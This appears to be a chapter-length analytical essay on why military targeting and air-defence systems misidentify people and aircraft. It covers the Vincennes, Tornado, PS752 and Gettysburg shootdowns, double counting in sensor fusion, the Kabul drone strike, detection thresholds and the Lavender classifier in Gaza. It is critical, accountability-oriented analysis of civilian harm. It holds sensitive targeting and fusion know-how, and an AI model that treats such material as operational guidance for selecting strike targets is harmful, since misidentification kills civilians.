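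The crew could have checked the aircraft's altitude by selecting it at any console and looking at a small readout. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a readout directly in front of him, and Crist concluded that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

Rogers was watching the large screens, which could show an aircraft's course, speed and typed label but not its altitude. He could therefore see the false identification there, but the altitude reading that contradicted the supposed descent was on the small display. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

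David Carlson, the captain of another ship, USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing without any of the emissions he expected from an F-14 and correctly judged it to be an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe had himself first told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but he argued that neither error was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been an assumed hostile that was closing on a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings.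 He has a point about the closing range and the silence, but "assumed hostile" was itself an inference, drawn from a rule about where aircraft took off.

### A Tornado classified as a missile, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both airmen. The software produced the wrong conclusion and the crew accepted it, whereas aboard Vincennes 15 years earlier, people drew most of the wrong conclusions even though the computer held the right data. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

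The battery's radar tracked an aircraft at about 18,000 feet, beginning its descent towards the airfield. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. From the flight path, the missing reply and other characteristics, the software classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

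The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Investigators could read the criteria and object to them because engineers had written them down, whereas a trained neural network contains no such written criteria.

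The classification also relied on the missing IFF reply. The lack of a reply is a measurement, but concluding from it that an aircraft is not friendly requires assuming that a friendly aircraft's transponder would work and that the battery queried it in a mode it could answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that the cockpit did not display the loss. The battery could query in an encrypted mode, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. A Tornado with a power fault might not have answered in Mode 1 either, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

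Broad criteria are dangerous near a busy airfield, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery each day, 1 in 200 has a dead transponder, and 1 in 10 of those flies a path that fits the criteria, the software will label a friendly aircraft as a missile about once every two days. The probability that a missile symbol is real depends on how often the enemy fires missiles, which the operator cannot learn from the symbol.

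The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of who was in the air. Their best check would have been to wait, since the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had mostly practised recognising generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

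*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed procedures, but it named those procedures among the causes, along with the classification criteria and the training. The British finding is more useful to anyone designing such a system, because some transponders will always fail.

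### A launcher with the wrong north, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence crew from Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing everyone on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, also called an SA-15, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Unlike the two radars discussed above, the crew's display showed the aircraft in the wrong place.

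A radar on a vehicle measures direction relative to the vehicle. To convert that into a compass direction, the system needs the vehicle's heading, so the crew must align the system with north. If the alignment is wrong, every direction on the display is wrong by the same angle, but range, height and speed remain correct.

Iran's civil aviation authority found in its *Factual Report* that the launcher was misaligned by 107 degrees. Janes (2020) reports that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, and that the airliner's apparent direction was 52 degrees. An aircraft on that course is flying north-east, from the south-west. Subtracting 107 degrees gives a course of 305 degrees, roughly north-west, which is how an aircraft would fly away from an airport to the south-east. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) puts the error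 at 105 degrees and agrees that it made a departing airliner appear to be approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

The radar had detected a real aircraft and measured its range correctly, but the system had derived the wrong direction, so the crew saw a target coming from where they expected an attack. Marking measured and inferred items differently would not have helped much, because most designers would class a bearing as measured. The crew needed to know when the launcher was last aligned, and against what.

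The Canadian team judged that a well-maintained SA-15, used properly, should let an operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. It also reasoned that earlier departures would have appeared to come from the wrong direction too, so the unit's commanders had missed many chances to find the error. The crew could have found it by comparing one known departure with the airport's position.

The strength of that last argument depends on a disputed timeline. The Canadian team wrote that the launcher had been deployed, and was likely operational, for six hours. According to Iran, the crew introduced the error when they moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, and the unit stayed on standby until 06:07. The airliner began its take-off roll at 06:11 and the crew fired the first missile shortly before 06:15, according to FlightGlobal. If Iran's times are right, the crew may have had only minutes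 to notice that the traffic looked odd.

Other people had the right information, since the centre that coordinated civil and military flights was receiving civil radar data and the military had the flight plan. The Government of Canada notes that Iran has not shown whether any of this reached the launcher. Iranian officials also said that the operator fired without permission, which no display would have prevented.

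### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The most recent of these cases involved USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another as both returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment in a report published a year later.

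The ship's radar had detected aircraft flying towards the carrier group, but the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared on screen as unknown contacts. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over the combat centre and did not know about the malfunction. A Business Insider account reposted by Ubirata Online adds that the crew mistook both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired from Yemen, where the Houthi movement had been attacking ships.

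To the new watch, "unknown" could have meant that the aircraft had given no friendly reply, which would be some evidence of a threat, or that the ship was unable to get one, which would be no evidence. The Patriot crew could not have known about the fault in the Tornado, but the fault on Gettysburg was in the ship's own equipment, and somebody on board could have explained it to the new watch in one sentence.

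The crew's other sources were also unreliable. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, kept dropping out, and that the ship's radar and the early-warning aircraft's radar both had problems. The ships had spent hours defending themselves against drones and missiles. Even so, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly.

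The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. In 1988 Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently, although Vincennes also had data on board that contradicted the crew's picture. The cases are not equal, because Rogers was in a gunfight and facing an aircraft that did not answer. But the investigators probably also differed in how much checking they expected from a captain.

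### Faults in the data and faults in people

Of the four accidents, a more open display would have been most likely to help in the Tornado case. "Descending, no reply, Mode 1 not queried" would have given the crew more reason to question the classification than a missile symbol did. Even then, a crew with one minute and that training might well have fired.

On Vincennes the correct altitude was already available. The failures in that case were mostly of attention and communication, since an officer did not look at his readout and another ship's captain kept a correct judgement to himself. The display made the crew more likely to misidentify the aircraft and to miss that it was climbing, but it did not make either error inevitable. The Iranian crew made a procedural mistake when they failed to realign the launcher, and all the directional data they saw afterwards was wrong.

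An equipment fault can also become a communication fault, as Gettysburg's broken IFF did once somebody aboard knew of it and nobody told the next watch. Operators therefore need to be told the condition of the equipment along with the data. An operator who knows that the IFF is down, or that nobody has aligned the launcher since it moved, can discount a conclusion without knowing how the software reached it.

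### The errors that crews catch

Inquiries begin with an accident, so they can't show how often operators notice a false label and hold their fire. Suppose one crew sees 100 false labels in a year and catches 97 of them, while another sees three and catches none. Each crew produces three accident reports, and the two look equally bad if the reports are the only evidence.

A few successes are on record only because they happened alongside a mistake. Carlson's correct judgement aboard USS Sides is known because another ship shot the airliner down. According to the account that Ubirata Online reposted, Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. If the ship had held fire on all three, there would probably have been no 152-page report.

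Accident reports are also weak evidence of what a crew saw. One Vincennes supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The tapes showed that the falling wreckage was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had several witnesses who reported a descent and little beyond the evidence from USS Sides to contradict them. Iran's inquiry into Flight 752 excluded military actions beyond those of the launcher's operator, so it provides little evidence of what the operator's commanders knew.

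These cases show that trained people can fail to catch a false inference. They also show some of the ways this happens, but not how often. Experiments on automation bias can measure the rate, because the experimenter knows how many wrong outputs each operator received.

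## Fusion: how combined sources can look more independent than they are

A second source is the usual protection against wrong inferences like those in the air-defence accidents. If an intercept and a satellite image both point to a missile launcher, the label is more likely to be right than if only one does. But this works only if the sources' errors are independent. Agreement means much less if the image analyst looked at that spot because of the intercept and expected to find a launcher, or if two reports repeat the same informant. Fusion combines the sources before the operator sees them, so the operator may see strong agreement without any sign of where it came from.

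*On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) traces information fusion back to sensors that tracked moving objects, mostly military targets. In the field's standard model, which dates from the 1980s, software first refines its estimate of each object, then of the situation, then of the threat. Misidentifying an object can therefore cause errors in every later step.

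### Evidence about identity

Take the truck beside the road again. Suppose one in ten trucks of that kind in the valley is a missile launcher, so the probability before any reports arrive is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of a launcher is four times as likely if the truck is a launcher as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, then multiplies the odds by 4 for each independent report:

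- odds after the reports = odds before × 4 × 4 × …, once for each report
- probability = odds / (1 + odds)
- one report: odds of 4/9, or 31%
- two reports: odds of 16/9, or 64%
- three reports: odds of 64/9, or 88%

Sources are "independent" here if, when a truck is really a fuel tanker, one source's false report of a launcher doesn't make a false report from another source more likely.

Now suppose all three reports come from one intercept. A signals unit issued it, a regional headquarters quoted it in a summary, and an allied service sent it back under its own heading. The two copies would have arrived whether or not the intercept was right, so they should multiply the odds by 1, leaving the probability at 31%. Software that treats the three reports as independent will show 88%. The operator will think the label has about a one in eight chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is more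 than two in three.

Partial copying is harder to spot. Suppose an analyst working alone reports a launcher 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, which gives the factor of 4. A second analyst repeats the first one's answer in half of all cases and works alone in the rest. If the first analyst reports a launcher, the second will too 90% of the time when there is one and 60% of the time when there isn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability of a launcher rises to 40% instead of 64%.

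### Estimates of position

Position estimates have the same weakness. Each comes with a variance, the square of its typical error, and if the errors are independent the standard rule is:

- 1 / fused variance = 1 / variance of A + 1 / variance of B
- fused position = fused variance × (position A / variance of A + position B / variance of B)

If two estimates each have a typical error of 10 metres, each has a variance of 100. Fusing them gives a variance of 50, which is a typical error of about 7 metres. The Kalman filter that updated the truck's track uses the same rule, with its own prediction as one of the two estimates.

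Fusing the two estimates improves accuracy when their errors partly cancel. If both estimates come from the same image and share the same error, the errors don't cancel, and the fused position still has a typical error of 10 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 8.7 metres.

A three-metre difference in the typical error can matter. Suppose a house stands 15 metres east of where the system places a target. If errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the target is really that far east or further is 1.7% with a typical error of 7 metres and 6.7% with a typical error of 10 metres. An operator who sees the smaller error when the sources share their data will underestimate this risk by a factor of four.

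### How a network counts one measurement twice

This can happen without anyone deliberately copying a report. Suppose a ship and a drone each locate a boat independently, with a typical error of 10 metres. The ship sends its estimate to the drone, which fuses the two estimates and correctly calculates a typical error of 7.1 metres. The drone then sends the result back. If the ship's software treats this result as new information and fuses it with the ship's original estimate, the ship's display will show an error of 5.8 metres instead of 7.1.

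No sensor has taken another measurement. The ship's own measurement now counts twice and makes up two-thirds of the estimate, so the real error is about 7.5 metres, slightly more than in the estimate the drone sent. If the ship passes its new estimate to the drone and the drone makes the same mistake, the drone's display will show an error of 4.5 metres when the real error is 7.2, and the displayed error will keep shrinking with each further exchange.

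Relaying is only one cause. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes a group of robots that share tracks, also lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and common models of how a target moves. A common model can lead drones to make the same error even when their sensors are entirely separate. If every drone's software assumes a boat will hold its speed and the boat slows, all of them will predict a position too far ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives reused maps as another cause, and says that fusing such estimates as if they were independent produces overconfident results.

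### Covariance intersection and the cost of caution

Designers often can't find out how far two estimates depend on each other. A cautious rule called covariance intersection gets around this. It dates from the 1990s, and *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) lists a 1996 paper by J. K. Uhlmann on fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown. For a single direction, the rule is:

- 1 / fused variance = w / variance of A + (1 − w) / variance of B

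The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the designer usually has the software choose the value that gives the smallest fused error. Because the two weights add up to one, the software never counts more than one estimate's worth of information. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion reduces the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. Likewise, two estimates with 10-metre errors produce a fused estimate with a 10-metre error. If the original errors were stated correctly, covariance intersection will not understate the fused error, whatever the true correlation is.

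Covariance intersection is pessimistic, a drawback that *State Estimation* (2026) points out. It treats all the data as totally correlated, so it cannot use information that really is independent. Four independent sensors with 10-metre errors could together locate a target to within about 5 metres, but covariance intersection leaves the error at 10 metres.

Covariance intersection does better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose two radars view a target at right angles, and each is accurate to 5 metres in range but only 50 metres sideways. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 7 metres in both directions, compared with about 5 metres for a method that assumes the radars are independent.

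A compromise is possible if somebody knows which part of the error the sources share. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) analyses a version that separates the possibly correlated part of each error from the independent part. Suppose each source's 10-metre error combines a 6-metre error from a terrain map that both sources use with an 8-metre error from its own sensor. The variances, 36 and 64, add up to 100. Averaging the two sources halves the sensor variance to 32 but leaves the map variance at 36, so the fused variance is 68 and the typical error is about 8.2 metres.

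So the same two measurements can appear on screen with an error of 7, 8 or 10 metres, depending on which rule an engineer chose. An operator who sees only the number can't tell whether it reflects good evidence or an optimistic assumption.

### Counting origins instead of reports

Software can't tell whether two sources share an origin by inspecting their estimates alone. Graf shows that two sources' errors can have the same size and shape and still be independent, or follow quite different patterns and be strongly correlated. Measuring the correlation requires both sources' errors at the same moments, and nobody has these for an enemy vehicle because its exact position isn't known.

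*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a similar point about labels. Two identical predictions may come from two photographs or from one photograph processed twice, and no fusion method that receives only the predictions and their quality scores can distinguish the two cases. The paper's method, PACT, therefore also requires a record of where each output came from. It groups outputs that share an origin, keeps the lowest support within each group, and adds the support across groups. Another reading of the same photograph can therefore lower the total but not raise it. For example, if three readings of one photograph give a label 5, 4 and 6 units of support, and a reading of a separate photograph gives it 3, the total is 4 + 3 = 7, rather than the 18 from adding all four readings.

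Jin and colleagues tested this on robots that hand objects to people, not on weapons. Their main benchmark has 31,200 simulated decisions based on a spoken command, the geometry of the scene and the risk along the robot's path. The geometry and the risk count as one origin because both derive from the same view of the scene. The team then duplicated each source in turn so that it appeared eight times. The chosen action never changed when the copies stayed grouped with the original, but it changed in 32.3% of 93,600 comparisons when the record listed the copies as separate origins.

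In another 2,400 benchmark cases, all three sources agreed with high confidence on the wrong action. The system required three separate origins for approval here and found two, so it asked for confirmation. With this check turned off, it approved all 2,400 wrong actions. It also approved them when the researchers changed only the record, so that the sources appeared to have three origins. The team built these cases to trigger the check, so the results show that it works as designed, but not how often sources agree on a wrong action in practice.

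An accurate record of origins is hard to keep, so the effect of errors matters. With errors introduced at a rate of 50%, wrongly splitting one origin into several led to wrong approvals in 4.92% of all decisions, compared with 1.06% for wrongly merging separate origins and 8.75% for ignoring origins altogether. Even a poor record was better than none here, and merging was the safer mistake. But on a set of handwritten digits, merging six separate views into one origin cut one model's accuracy from 98% to about 35%.

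Ordinary testing may not reveal double counting either. In 4 of 12 tests on the digits, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of how accurate the probabilities were, but made the system worse at ranking its answers by reliability. A developer who introduced double counting could therefore see better scores and keep it.

The benefit also depends on the setting. In a study with real camera footage, PACT made no wrong approvals in 720 decisions for each of two models, and neither did a method that counted every output separately. These results show that a targeting system would need origins in its records before it could group outputs by origin, but not how much that grouping would improve the system.

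### A located phone and an identified person

Signals intelligence adds a further problem because it locates a device. To link a phone to a person whom a force may attack, someone has to establish that the phone belongs to a particular person, that this person has it now, and that the figure in the drone video is carrying it. People lend phones, swap SIM cards and leave handsets at home or in somebody else's car.

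Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a phone belongs to a militant commander, 80% sure that he has it with him today if it is his, and 70% sure that he is the man on the screen if he has it. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Locating the phone to within 5 metres instead of 50 makes it easier to pick out the right man in the video, but doesn't make the other two judgements more certain. Location accuracy matters most in crowded places. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 50 metres contains about 80 people, and one with a radius of 400 metres contains about 5,000.

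The phone can also make separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. A location fix, an intercepted call and a month of travel records may come from three different collections, so a system that identifies origins by sensor and time would count three origins. But if all three are attached to the commander's name because of one database entry that links him to the number, a mistake in that entry makes all three wrong. The record of origins has to include that entry as well as the sensors.

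Officials can also come to doubt a target's identity after the missile has hit the person it was aimed at. Airwars, which tracks reports of civilian harm, describes a strike that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, alongside his sheep. A US official later admitted, "we are no longer confident we killed a senior AQ [al-Qaeda] official".

### The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

In Kabul, people rather than fusion software concluded that several streams of information confirmed one another. The United States was evacuating people from the city's airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. CENTCOM's press briefing transcript, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), gives the official timeline.

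In the 36 hours before the strike, more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks reached US commanders at the airport and the strike cell, the team that ran the operation from Qatar. McKenzie said these were typically based on signals, with some human reports, and that some corroborated each other while others conflicted. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Intelligence also pointed to a compound supposedly used by planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six drones watched the compound that morning. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52, and the strike cell followed it for eight hours.

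The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. In NPR's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022), the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan said of the drone video, "He is doing his job." At 4:53 p.m. a missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

McKenzie's briefing and accounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine and Just Security make it possible to compare what the strike cell saw with how it understood it:

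| On the video | The strike cell's reading | The likely truth |
|---|---|---|
| A computer bag changes hands | Suspicious, because the airport bombing had involved one | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men load containers into the car | Explosives | Water for a home with an erratic supply |
| A man approaches the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
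| A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

Each interpretation depended on analysts' existing suspicion of the car. In a city with water shortages, containers in the back of a Corolla are weak evidence of a bomb unless the driver has just come from a bomb-maker's house. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, which summarises documents the Times obtained, reports that analysts judged one package to be explosives from its size and how carefully Ahmadi handled it.

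The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of the official review, attributes the civilian casualties (CIVCAS) to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias, usually treated as a psychological fault, here also resembles double counting. The link to the compound gave the strike cell one reason to suspect the car. That suspicion made the containers look like explosives, and the supposed explosives then counted as a further reason to suspect the car. The same error occurred in the earlier example, when the ship's own measurement came back to it and was counted as new information.

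Having many reports and drones could not correct this. The 60 reports described several possible plots, including rockets and suicide vests, so they were evidence that somebody would attack, but mostly not about this car. At about 11:20 the strike cell heard that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, just as Ahmadi and his passengers were unloading bags and jugs. As McKenzie described it, that report contained a person, a city and an activity, but no car. Many people in Kabul must have been unloading something at that hour. The six drones could locate the car very well but could not show what was in the jugs.

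Even the link to the compound is in doubt. McKenzie said in September 2021 that ISIS-K had definitely used the compound, because militants fired rockets from there the next day. In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the official review, told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was linking it to a particular house and car, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. By then Said had interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, so his later account deserves more weight. But he did not disclose the intelligence that first led drones to Ahmadi, according to The Intercept (2021), so outsiders can't count how many separate origins it had.

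Some information that conflicted with the strike cell's picture did not reach it in time. CIA analysts, who were in a different place from the strike cell, reportedly saw signs of children at the site. Teams supporting the drones could add context only through a secure chat. The strike cell also did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid organisation's office. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), in January 2023 the Times published partly redacted documents from an earlier military investigation. The documents contain many sworn statements of concern about civilian casualties, though these describe concerns after the strike.

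Said stressed how little time the strike cell had and advised against applying his findings to other drone strikes. Just Security disagrees, because the strike cell was using methods that the military had refined over many years. The strike cell's defenders could fairly argue that even a modest probability is worth acting on when a bomb might kill hundreds, but a missile was not the only way to act. McKenzie said that US forces had also closed the airport gates to reduce the risk. A commander who believes that a car is 31% likely to carry a bomb may reasonably close a gate, but would need far better evidence to destroy the car beside a family home.

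### What the operator would need to see

A single fused score can't provide that evidence. In the truck example, if a report against the launcher label divides the odds by 4, a score of 31% could mean one report in favour, three copies of one report (correctly counted as one), or two independent reports in favour and one against. In the last case, the operator should find out why a source disagrees before doing anything else, but the score doesn't show that one does.

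*Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a source that is available and a source that supports a particular claim. In one example, a system estimates a distance and then loses its range sensor. It may remain just as confident because a stored map favours the same answer, although the map adds no new observation. The paper proposes keeping separate records of what current observations support, what other information supports, and where each item came from. This is difficult to do with realistic data. In the paper's simulations, software linked claims to exactly the right objects only 17% of the time, and the link between a claim and its object also failed in Kabul.

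For the truck, a useful display might need only a few lines:

- launcher: three reports, one origin (an intercept)
- position: two estimates, both from the same satellite image
- against: one report, from a drone crew that sees a fuel tanker

An operator could read this in a few seconds and know what to ask for next, such as a fresh image from another sensor. It should also include the age of each origin, since an old report and a new one may differ only because the truck has moved.

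A display could give each origin an arbitrary number, since agencies will object that naming origins exposes informants and secret methods. An operator would then see that two reports share an origin without learning what it is. Whoever assigns the numbers would have to check for shared maps, database links and the tips that prompted analysts to look, as well as shared sensors. Two informants who heard the same rumour would still appear as two origins unless someone who knew them both noticed the connection.

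## Filtering and confidence: what is left out and what the score means

A display can show the one report that contradicts a launcher label only if earlier software passed that report on. The screen doesn't indicate that evidence was discarded, so a courtyard where the software found no trace of civilians looks the same as one where it found faint traces and dropped them.

### How signs of civilians drop out

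Suppose software searches drone video of a courtyard for weapons and children, and reports only detections that score above 0.6. A long object scores 0.62 as a rifle, and a small figure scores 0.58 as a child. The operator sees a box marked "weapon" and nothing about a child, although the scores were nearly equal.

Using one threshold for both treats two very different mistakes as equally bad. If a score is a true probability, a detection is worth showing whenever the expected cost of hiding it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which gives a simple rule:

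- threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If overlooking a child is 99 times as bad as making an operator look twice at a shadow, the confidence threshold for children should be 0.01. In practice that is probably too low, because so many false detections would make real children harder to notice. But the rule gives no reason to use the same threshold for children as for weapons.

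Lowering a threshold doesn't help if the software has no label for the fact that matters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

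The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it had no label for labourers going home. It is unclear what else the commander knew.

Ranking can create a threshold that nobody chose. If staff can review 300 detections a day, the cut-off is the score of the 300th-ranked detection. That might be 0.8 on a busy day and 0.4 on a quiet one, but the staff get 300 entries either way. A ranking by military importance also takes no account of civilians unless its designers made it rank targets lower when there are signs of civilians.

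Display rules can make missing data look like fact. In October 2023 Israeli officers showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured according to how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch (2024) says the tool behind the map tracked more than a million mobile phones, mainly through the cell towers they connected to. Officers said the tool helped them decide what the military could do in an area and with which weapons. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and the war had damaged its phone network, so a phone could disappear from the data because its battery was flat, even if its owner had stayed.

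Say a block had 1,000 working phones before the war and 200 now. The map would colour it as 80% empty. If half the phones still in the block have no power, 400 are there, twice as many as the map shows. With a separate colour for blocks with poor phone coverage, commanders would have seen where the count might be too low.

Human Rights Watch also found population figures for each block in the source code of an Israeli military website. The figures matched ten-year-old census data. The organisation could not confirm what the military used them for, but they resembled descriptions of the data behind the map.

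### One million people and a small error rate

Filtering people is harder than filtering vehicles on a military road, because almost everyone in a population is a civilian. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters. A classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 people, which is 9,800 people. The table shows the effect of loosening the threshold to catch more fighters.

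| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 90% | 95% |
| Share of others flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Others flagged | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a fighter | 65% | 39% |

The looser threshold adds 20,600 names, of which only 1,000 are fighters. Each added name has about a 5% chance of being a fighter, far below the 39% average for the whole list. An operator who opens one of these entries may see the same screen as before, with a name, a photograph and the word "flagged".

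The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how common fighters are in the population. With the strict threshold, 96% of flags would be right in a group where one person in five is a fighter, but only 15% where one in 500 is. A developer who tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find that 99% of its flags were right. Since these figures all describe the same software, an accuracy figure is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what mix of people it was calculated for.

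### Lavender

The best-known account of such a classifier is *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what the officers said.

According to the officers, Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence Unit 8200, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book lists inputs such as phone contacts, social media connections and photographs. Signs that could raise a rating include belonging to a WhatsApp group with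 a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Human Rights Watch notes that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which of these it uses.

A 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science offers some evidence about the training. Human Rights Watch identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the software a set of people whom the military suspects of belonging to an armed group and a much larger set of unlabeled people. The software then looks for others who resemble the suspects. No one in the data is a confirmed civilian, so developers can't count false alarms directly and someone has to check a sample by hand.

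The method can work well if the known militants are typical of the unknown ones, so Human Rights Watch is a little harsh in saying that it relies largely on guesswork when applied to a whole population. But that condition probably wasn't met here. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were junior. Lavender's examples would then have come disproportionately from better-known militants.

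The training labels were also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as "Hamas operatives". Software that reproduces these labels perfectly will mark rescue workers as operatives, and its developers will count those results as correct.

### A moving threshold and a fixed error rate

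About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of the results accurate, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists, according to +972 Magazine. If the sample was 300 people, the true figure would probably lie between about 87% and 93%, so sampling error matters less than the uncertainty about what the 90% measured.

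The staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a police officer could count as a correct result without being a fighter. The figure also applied only to the threshold in force at the time. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that under broader definitions the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". This fits the table above, where the names added by a looser threshold are much less likely to be correct than those already on the list.

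At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the 90% accuracy had held for all of them, about 33,300 would have been marked correctly and 3,700 in error. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published earlier in the war, cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but together they would suggest that it missed few militants. Unless that was true or the estimate was too low, either Lavender's accuracy fell as the threshold dropped or the list used a wider definition of membership.

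The officers said they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. For junior targets, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The check had some value. If half of the 9,800 civilians wrongly flagged under the strict threshold were women, removing them would raise the chance that a flag was right from 65% to 79%. But every wrongly flagged man would stay on the list. That includes any son, older brother or other man to whom a target had given his phone, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way.

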